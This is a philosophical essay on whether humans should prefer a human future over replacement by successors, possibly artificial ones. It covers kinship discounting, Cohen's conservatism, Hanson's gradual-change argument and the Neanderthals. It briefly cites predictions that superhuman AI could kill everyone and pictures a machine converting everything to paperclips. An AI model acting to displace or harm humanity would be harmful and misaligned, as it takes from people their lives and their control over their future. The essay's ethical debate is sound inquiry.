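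People mostly marry someone from nearby who speaks their language, so Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built models in which groups live largely apart and only a few people move between them. Even in these models, according to Hawks, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today lived only three or four thousand years ago. Olson writes in *Research on Ancestry* that a few thousand years earlier, each person was an ancestor of either everyone living today or no one living today. Scientific American reports that this point fell between 5300 and 2200 BC.

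The dates depend on guesses about how often people migrated. Hawks thinks these guesses were probably too low, because ancient DNA has since revealed a great deal of mixing. He also says that most living people have probably inherited no DNA from their most recent common ancestor.

If people keep moving around at least as much as they used to, the same thing will happen with descendants. By the year 7000, Ana, her neighbour and Viktor will each probably be an ancestor of every human being or of none. If all three have descendants then, they will have exactly the same ones, so Ana can't want her own line to be alive without wanting every other surviving line to be alive too.

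One might object that Ana's genetic stake hasn't shrunk. If every couple has two children, her two children each carry half of her DNA, her four grandchildren each carry a quarter, and so on, so each generation carries about one full copy in total. This still holds once her descendants have spread through a steady population of eight billion, when the average person carries about one eight-billionth of her DNA. Someone who wanted as much of her own DNA as possible to exist would therefore lose as much from a replacement in five thousand years as from one in a hundred.

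Hardly anyone cares about the total amount of their DNA, though. Ana loves her granddaughter because she has known her since birth, and she would love her just as much if the girl were adopted. A person who did care about the amount of her DNA could ask someone to keep it frozen, and the successors might be willing to do so.

### A chain of love

The Australian philosopher John Passmore tried to show how people who love only those they know can still look after the remote future. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974) he argued that humans must stop living as predators on the rest of the living world, but as Grey (2004) recalls, he rejected radical revisions of ethics and remained unashamedly human-centred. Passmore thought that people can't love their grandchildren's grandchildren, because they don't know them. But in what he called a chain of love, a woman who loves her grandchildren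 hopes that they will one day have grandchildren to love, in a world fit for them to live in.

The chain doesn't require Ana to feel anything about the year 7000. *Caring for the future* describes how concern naturally fades from children to grandchildren to great-grandchildren, until it is indistinguishable from indifference. It considers this fortunate, since loving one's own children is exhausting enough. Norman Care, whose work made the problem well known in environmental philosophy, was more pessimistic. As *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations, and the Idea of Leaving the Earth* (2019) explains, he thought future people were too faceless for us to love, and that we couldn't feel solidarity with people who can't exchange ideas with us. He said that if someone claimed to be moved by love of future people, something else must have caused the feeling, perhaps a drug.

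The same paper repeats two stories that seem to contradict him. During the famine of 1921, starving villagers on the Volga refused to eat the seed grain in the next field, saying "We do not steal from the future." During the siege of Leningrad, the edible seeds in an agricultural institute remained untouched while nearly a million people starved. But seed grain feeds next year's village, so Passmore's chain can explain their restraint without assuming that they loved humans thousands of years away.

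In this chain, each generation looks after the next two or three and trusts them to do the same. That is enough to keep soil fertile and libraries open, because neglect would soon hurt somebody's grandchildren. It works badly for harms that arrive many generations later. If a buried container of nuclear waste will leak in five thousand years, nobody until shortly before then has a grandchild in danger. Similarly, if a decision made today would replace humanity in the year 7000, the first hundred or so generations would have no children or grandchildren to protect from it.

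The chain also doesn't have to end with the last humans. If they raised their successors, taught them to talk and came to love them, they would want those successors to have someone to love in turn. Passmore's reason for caring about posterity would then apply to nonhuman posterity too.

*Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (Howarth, 1992) bases a similar chain on duty. We owe today's children a decent life, and part of what we owe them is the chance to give their own children one, and so on indefinitely. This duty need not weaken as affection does, because each link is as strong as the one before. But it covers only how people treat the children they have. If people in the year 7000 freely decide not to have any, there are no children they have failed.

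### Whether we know what remote people will want

Martin Golding, in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), doubted that we owe remote generations much, because we don't know what to want for them. He thought we have obligations only to members of our moral community, who must share with us some idea of a good human life. We can expect our grandchildren to share one, but the further ahead we look, the less we can expect this. Golding suspected that it might be best not to plan for remote generations at all.

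Golding overstates our ignorance. A scribe in Sumer five thousand years ago might have hoped in vain that we would still worship the goddess Inanna, but he could have guessed correctly that we would want bread, beer and children who don't die of fever. Likewise, we can know that radioactive water would be bad for people in the year 7000 without knowing what they will think of the good life, so Golding's doubt does not excuse the leaking container.

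It does more to undermine the wish that the people of that time should be *human*. If Ana wants this because humans will care about what she cares about, she is in the scribe's position. Humans may give up music, or friendship as we know it, while the successors may keep both. If the replacement is a hundred years away, she has good grounds for thinking that humans would understand her better than anyone else would. At five thousand years those grounds are weak, and at a million she has no better idea of what humans would be like than of what the successors would be like.

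### Caring less because people are later

One can also care less about future people simply because they are in the future. Economists call this pure time preference. It appears as the term δ in their standard formula for the return that a public investment should earn,

r = δ + ηg

Here *g* is the rate at which consumption grows, and η measures how much less an extra pound matters to people who are better off. If later generations will be richer, ηg is a reason to discount future money, but only δ discounts their wellbeing.

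In the debate about climate change, William Nordhaus set δ, the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted, at 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity will have died out. At 1.5%, a person's wellbeing in ten years counts for 86% as much as it would today, and in a hundred years for 23%. One person's wellbeing today would outweigh that of more than 10³² people living five thousand years from now.

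Most moral philosophers think δ, the discount rate for time alone, should be zero. Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The cut hurts that child as much as it would have hurt a child today, and it seems absurd that the injury should matter only a quarter as much because of its date.

Discounting for time also gives no reason to prefer humans to their successors. If wellbeing in the year 7000 counts for almost nothing, whether it is human or not, then it hardly matters whether humans or successors exist at that date. Anyone who is calm about a distant replacement for this reason would have to be just as calm about everyone alive then being tortured.

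### Discounting for kinship

Mogensen discusses what he calls discounting for kinship in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*. Ana may care more about her granddaughter than about a stranger without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. If she may also care a little less about each generation as it becomes less closely related to her, her concern will decline over time, though not because of the date itself. Kinship here covers any family relationship, biological or not, that gives people reasons to favour one another.

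Parfit spent less than a page on this idea, in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, and raised two objections to using it to justify the usual discount rate. He thought special relationships make no difference when we are inflicting grave harm. He also thought the discounting must level off. He wrote that we owe something even to strangers, and that "We ought not to give *less* weight to effects on our own descendants."

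Mogensen rejects the first objection. Suppose you could divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Many people think you may, but surely you would have a much stronger reason not to if the one were your own child. So relationships do seem to matter to the morality of harm, at least by making it worse to harm those close to us. It is less clear that they make it less wrong to harm strangers, which is what Parfit would have cared about.

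Mogensen accepts that the discounting must level off, but denies that this is a problem. When a discount rate declines over time, a plan can look right today but wrong to the people who have to carry it out later, and economists regard this as inconsistent. Mogensen replies that different generations are different people with different children, so disagreement between them doesn't make any of them inconsistent.

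Suppose Ana gives a stranger's wellbeing a weight of 1 and her child's a weight of 101, and the extra 100 halves with each generation. Her grandchild then has a weight of 51, her descendants in the tenth generation about 1.2, and those in the two-hundredth almost exactly 1. The weight never falls below a stranger's. Mogensen applies the same kind of limit to the whole community. He thinks it plausible that a future person's wellbeing should never count for less than 1/500 of a present person's, whereas a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year would reduce it to about 1/1,710 after five hundred years.

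Mogensen argues that a group can have reasons its members lack, so family feeling could help justify a policy for the whole world even though it will be a long time before most people are Ana's relatives. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a third child are drowning, and the two parents can save two of the children, but only by working together. Individually, each parent cares only that her own child is one of the two, but together they have most reason to save the son and the daughter. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have more reason to favour the next generation, who are *our* children, than the one after it.

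This seems to let the current generation give people in the far future very little weight, because nobody now alive is a stranger to the world community. But Mogensen points out that there could have been strangers. If we discovered human beings on another planet, we would have to give their wellbeing some weight, and it would be odd if we could ignore our remote descendants merely because no humans happen to live on other planets.

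He also thinks most of this favouritism is permitted rather than required. A father may buy his daughter an expensive present when he could buy a cheap one and donate the difference to poor children, but he does nothing wrong if he makes the donation. So Ana may care less about people in the year 7000 than about her grandchildren, but nobody could reproach her much for caring about people in the year 7000 more than kinship requires.

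Unlike time discounting, kinship discounting therefore still gives the humans of the year 7000 the full weight of strangers. The successors are also strangers, and their lives are equally good, so they get the same weight.

### The argument from distance

These results suggest a general argument against insisting on a human future:

1. Reasons that come from our own families, friends and projects fade with time, and practically nothing is left of them in the far future.
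2. Impartial reasons do not favour humans over successors whose lives are equally good.
3. Therefore, anyone who still insists on humans in the far future is relying on species membership alone.

The argument does not apply to a replacement ten years away. It has some force when the replacement is a hundred years away and would be strongest at five thousand or a million years, if both premises were true.

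The claim that reasons weaken with distance is right about Ana's descendants, the doctor's cure and nearly everything else that people do for particular others. But it is easy to accept for a bad reason. A replacement in a million years may leave us calm because we can't picture anyone it would happen to. To check, Ana can imagine that she belongs to the last human generation, a million years from now, and that the children's playground outside her window has been empty for some time. If that strikes her as terrible, she had overlooked a reason because it was so remote. But that reason would belong to the people of that time, who may not feel as she does. If they are happy to let the successors take over, she has no reason to feel sorry for them.

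A more serious difficulty for the argument is that not every partial reason depends on closeness. A football supporter doesn't care less about his club's future the further ahead it lies, and he may hope the club will exist long after all the players he has watched are dead. If Williams was right that "it's a human being" can be a reason in itself, or if Setiya was right that we have special reasons to care about human beings, it is hard to see why the year should matter, since a baby in a burning building in the year 7000 would still be human. So loyalty to the species need not weaken with distance in time.

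The thing Ana is loyal to can disappear. The languages, jokes and recipes she loves will have changed past recognition in five thousand years, and hardly any of them are likely to exist in a million. She could say that this doesn't matter as long as people have handed things on without a break, just as a club can change its players, ground and colours and still be the same club. But the successors also received what they have from us without a break. If that continuity is enough to keep her loyal, her loyalty can pass to them. If she is loyal only to *Homo sapiens*, it can't, but then a million years of evolution could leave her with nothing to be loyal to even if no successors arrived.

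The claim about impartial reasons also needs qualifying. Frick's idea that humanity has final value applies however far ahead the replacement lies. Successors may have final value too, and if only the amount of value mattered, replacing humanity with equally good successors would make no difference. But if Cohen's conservatism is right, humanity's existence is already some reason to keep it rather than replace it with them. That reason does not weaken with time, and it is impartial as long as we value humanity for what it is and not because it is ours.

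The reason to preserve what makes humanity valuable neither weakens nor strengthens as the replacement lies further ahead, and other reasons can outweigh it. It might break a tie between humans and successors, but it would not justify much sacrifice by the humans concerned. It would be weaker still if the successors had kept most of what made humanity valuable, since less would be lost.

So the conclusion that only species membership is left as a reason is too strong. Someone who objects to a replacement five thousand years from now may be relying on the value of something that already exists, or on love for a shared history that she hopes will still be going on then. The argument does work against people who appeal to their grandchildren, their life's work or the family line as if these could settle what should happen in the year 7000. It also works against anyone who admits that the successors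 would carry on everything she values and live as well as we do, and objects only that they would belong to another species.

Even the reasons that still hold don't give Ana much authority over the people of that time. She can leave them books, clean water and a letter explaining what she loved about human life. If they read the letter and still prefer to be succeeded by somebody else, she can't claim to know their world better than they do. English courts long ago stopped landowners from controlling their estates forever after they died, and far less was at stake in those cases.

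## Gradual change, sudden replacement and the time after it

If people will change beyond recognition in a million years, it may seem odd to object to equally different beings arriving next year. The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson has argued along these lines for more than a decade. He suspects that much of the fear of artificial successors is really fear of how any descendants might turn out.

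### The argument from gradual change

Hanson (2012) commented on "Intelligence Explosion", a book chapter in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon feared that machines would surpass us in manufacturing, science and strategy, and might destroy us incidentally. Hanson quoted the chapter, replacing words like "machines" with "descendants", and thought the worry still made sense. Human power has grown throughout history, that growth has sped up, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Older people therefore increasingly live alongside younger ones who are more powerful and want different things. Hanson thought it mattered little whether the younger ones were machines or "biological meat".

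Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, made a similar reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He summarises their argument as the claim that we can't tell from a mind's training what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson objects that the same argument applies to our human descendants, because selection and culture will also change them in ways we can't predict.

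His position suggests the following argument:

1. Even if we never build artificial successors, our descendants will in time differ from us as much as such successors would.
2. We do not object to that.
3. A quick replacement would bring about the same kind of change, only sooner.
4. Therefore, if we object to a quick replacement, we are objecting only to its speed.

This is a demand for consistency. Someone who came to see the two changes as alike could meet it by dropping their objection to the quick one or by starting to object to the slow one.

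### Whether our descendants will differ from us as much

Given enough time, our descendants' bodies and customs could change almost without limit, but it is less clear that their values could. *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggests to Hanson that people's core values, such as happiness, have hardly changed. He replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Both may be partly right. A Spartan mother who would rather have a dead son than a cowardly one had values that most of us find appalling, but she would still have tried to avoid being burned, as we do.

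How successors differ from us also matters. A human in the year 7000 might share none of Ana's tastes and still feel pain and delight, while a machine might feel nothing.

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) begins with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Google's cofounder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander can imagine siding with Page if robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue about politics and make art that we couldn't understand, and with Musk if an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He would be more willing to accept successors who were conscious, lived as distinct individuals and cared about art, science and philosophy. Human descendants would almost certainly be conscious individuals, at least while they had brains like ours. Alexander doesn't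 think that successors he would be happy with will appear by default.

Hanson's bolder reply is that AIs won't be strangers at all. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls them "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He argues that AIs will pass on our genes because we are giving them our laughter, friendship, law and curiosity. He thinks fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants.

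But as someone replied beneath Hanson's 2012 comment, we could also call a computer virus our descendant, but that wouldn't oblige us to treat it like a child. Natural selection is a poor guide to what we should want in any case. It spreads whatever leaves the most copies, yet couples who use contraception are not making a moral mistake.

Hanson compares hostility to AI with a ban on leaving the Earth for fear that settlers in space will one day outnumber the people at home and perhaps kill them. He thinks the ban makes no sense while there are no settlers, because they too would be our descendants. However, good evidence that they would come back and kill everyone would be a reason not to send them, even if they were our grandchildren.

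### Whether anyone objects to slow change

Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, thinks the most neglected goal for the distant future is keeping humanity human. He treats it as an axiom that the future's moral worth depends on whether we can recognise it as human. This makes him consistent, but it seems too harsh. If Vonnegut's furry swimmers were in agony, we would want their pain to stop whether or not we recognised them as human. It is more reasonable merely to hope for a future we would recognise.

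Hanson also worries about some slow changes. The podcast The Trajectory introduces him as warning that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order.

Most people have never thought about the matter, so their not objecting doesn't mean they approve. It is also hard to know what one could do. Hanson gave the name "value totalitarians" to central powers that would control everything to prevent unwanted changes in values. He pointed out that we teach our children values but are revolted by brainwashing them until they can no longer question anything. That is a good reason not to stop slow change by force. But a mother who would never brainwash her son may still hope that he doesn't grow up cruel, and she would certainly refuse to give him a drug that would make him cruel tomorrow.

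### What speed makes possible

Slow change, unlike a sudden replacement, lets people reverse course if they dislike the results, as Americans did when they banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. It also gives them the years they need to teach their children what they love, and lets the children decide what to keep.

People may not use these opportunities well. Latin, for example, turned into French without anyone agreeing that it should. If each generation dropped 1% of what it had inherited, people two hundred generations later would have only about 13% of what we have now. Successors who replaced us next year and carried on 80% of it would preserve far more. So although slow change gives people more say in what they lose, they may still lose more in the end.

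Hanson asks why he should care about clock time rather than how much happens to the creatures concerned. Suppose artificial minds live a thousand times faster than we do. They could go through forty generations of gradual change in one of our years. But Ana's granddaughter is the one who needs time to adjust, and the change would be sudden for her because she would be only a year older.

Rapid change also means that people live alongside their successors. We can't harm humans who lived a million years ago, but people who live alongside much stronger successors can lose their homes, their work and their lives. Hanson's explanation of conflict between generations depends on this overlap, so he can't treat speed as affecting only when the replacement happens.

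He could reply that we should then object to killing and theft, whoever commits them, and this seems right. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill us and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want to stop them. We also wouldn't call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. Alexander appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force.

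Those rights also protect people against slow replacement. If successors drove the humans out of one valley every century for ten thousand years, the change would be gradual, but the people in each valley would still lose their homes.

### Keeping what already exists

Cohen argued in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) that we should be biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist. If he is right, even a peaceful replacement of humanity by better beings might involve a loss. He distinguished *particular value*, which a thing has as the particular thing it is, from *personal value*, which it has through its relation to someone.

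In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his David and use its rare material to make an even more beautiful Eve. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should leave David alone. Cohen applied both kinds of value to human beings, who are valuable creatures and also "are us". He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, partly because those traits belong to the package we cherish.

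This view is attractive partly because it does not claim that humans are superior. Pugh and colleagues explain that if we had been very different, that other nature would have been the one to preserve. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that preferring what we are used to can be fully rational, and that a bias towards existing things of value may help to justify this preference. His argument offers a possible reply to the objection that the view is only a habit.

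The bias has limits. Cohen thought that justice always overrides it, and that a large enough gain can. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, expresses the second limit as a formula. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing gets, we should replace it only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

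Taken literally, the bias towards humanity can allow a sudden replacement but rule out gradual change to the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity is worth 100 and gets an extra weight of 30. Successors worth 120 should not replace it, but successors worth 140 may. If we instead went from 100 to 140 in four steps of 10, and each stage also got an extra weight of 30, every step would fail the test because it adds only 10.

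Cohen could answer that small steps don't replace anything. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it is, though not exactly *as* it is. The college can repair its roof and elect new fellows and still be All Souls. But many small changes might turn it into a hotel, and it would be hard to say when the college had ended.

Bader makes another point that helps Hanson. He thinks Cohen's bias protects anything that will exist whatever we choose, including future things. If something is certain to replace humans as they are now, and we can only choose between much-altered descendants and machines, the bias gives us no reason to regret the replacement. It also gives us no reason to prefer the descendants if both would have equal particular value.

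However, Bader finds it unclear what Cohen would say if the replacement were certain but we could choose its date. The answer is easy for a person. Ana is going to die, but her family would much rather she died in twenty years than on Friday.

Particular value may also be hard to apply to a whole species. Pugh and colleagues point out that only particular human beings exist now, not an abstract "humanity", and that future humans don't exist yet. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* argues that Cohen's conservatism needs support from a reasonable partiality for humanity. If so, much of the force of Cohen's view depends on humanity being our own species.

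### What happened to the Neanderthals

Humans have already replaced other humans. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after our ancestors arrived. Neanderthals made tools, used fire and seem to have looked after their injured. In Shanidar Cave in Iraq, archaeologists found the skeleton of a man who had lived for years with a damaged eye and a withered arm.

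Nobody knows exactly why the Neanderthals died out. There were never many of them, so a harsh climate, inbreeding or competition for game could have been enough. Our ancestors may have killed some, though there is little direct evidence, and certainly had children with others. Geneticists published a first draft of the Neanderthal genome in 2010 and estimated that 1% to 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals. Most estimates are now between 1% and 2%, with a few tenths of a percent in people of mainly African descent. A person with about 1.6% has as much DNA from Neanderthals as they would get, on average, from one great-great-great-great-grandparent.

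If people's DNA is on average 1% Neanderthal, the eight billion of us carry the equivalent of eighty million complete Neanderthal genomes. There is far more Neanderthal DNA today than when Neanderthals were alive. Most of it consists of copies of the same pieces, and nobody knows a single Neanderthal word or joke. Anyone who thinks humanity would live on in machines that had merely picked up a few of our habits could ask whether the Neanderthals are living on in us.

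Hardly anyone grieves for the Neanderthals, partly because nobody alive ever knew one and we don't know what we are missing. Other reasons are less innocent. People long portrayed Neanderthals as stooping brutes, and none survived to correct that portrayal. We also benefit from their absence because we have their land. Our successors could be just as calm about our end for the same reasons, and their calm wouldn't show that it was no loss.

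Other human species ended too, and some may have slowly turned into later ones. If so, there was no last generation, and parents never noticed that their children belonged to a new species. The argument from gradual change rests on comparing replacement with this kind of ending. But a Neanderthal woman who watched the last children of her band grow up would have known that something was ending. It would not have comforted her that strangers would one day build cathedrals, and we wouldn't call her a narcissist for wishing there could be more of her people.

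Even if our ancestors killed a Neanderthal family to take their cave, and none of us would have been born otherwise, we can be glad to exist without approving of the killing. A man whose grandparents met in a refugee camp owes his existence to a war, but he can still think nobody should have started it.

### Once the successors are here

If we decide not to create successors, nobody will exist to complain of being left out. Once successors exist, they can suffer, make plans and love one another, and killing them is murder. In time they will also have homes, friendships and graves to visit.

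Pugh and colleagues vary their example so that Michelangelo has enough material left to make Eve without harming David. After making Eve, he immediately thinks of an even better statue, but he would have to destroy Eve to make it. They find Eve's destruction easier to accept than David's, because people have admired David for centuries and Eve has no such history. That may be right about statues, but a successor created yesterday already has a claim not to be killed.

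Bader notices that the bias Cohen defends seems to favour the successors once they have replaced us. Suppose again that humanity is worth 100, with an extra weight of 30, and its successors would be worth 120. Beforehand, we would be giving up 130 to gain 120, so we should refuse. Afterwards, the successors exist and also have an extra weight. If it is 30, they count for 150, and the replacement looks like a gain of 20. Bader considers this a problem for Cohen, because we would have to lament the replacement in advance and then perhaps rejoice in it.

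In ordinary life, people cope with such changes quite well. A woman might beg her sixteen-year-old niece to wait before having a baby, and then adore the baby. She doesn't have to conclude that her advice was bad.

Someone in a hurry to build successors might exploit this and count on everyone having to accept them once they exist. Similarly, a man who builds a house on his neighbour's land can argue that pulling it down would be a waste. That is a good reason to settle the question before building starts. But the successors, unlike the man who built the house, would have done nothing wrong by coming into existence.

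Suppose successors took nearly all the land from humans three hundred years ago. Everyone who took part is dead, and their descendants share the planet with a few thousand humans. It would be wrong for the humans to kill these descendants or drive them out with nowhere to go, but the humans can still ask for land, a say in how the planet is run and the freedom to raise children. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and one can support that claim without wanting everyone else to leave South Dakota.

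Living alongside the successors might cost them some land and some patience. But unlike Ingrid's colony, it wouldn't require anyone to die.

### Killing people for the sake of a better future

If someone plans to replace us by force, the people he means to kill object now. He may be right that nobody will hold it against the successors in ten thousand years, but the indifference of people who aren't yet born doesn't cancel that objection.

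A good future would seldom require killing people. Suppose the successors could flourish for a million years, and that people had freely agreed to have no more children. Waiting a hundred years for nearly everyone to die naturally would take only 0.01% of that time from the successors. Even someone who judges actions only by their results would need very strong evidence that waiting was impossible before killing eight billion people to avoid that delay.

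A total utilitarian could answer that a hundred years of a vast and happy population might contain more good than the rest of our lives. If that population were large enough, killing us would produce more good overall. But most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with her organs, even though that would also produce more good overall, and those five patients are already alive, unlike the future population.
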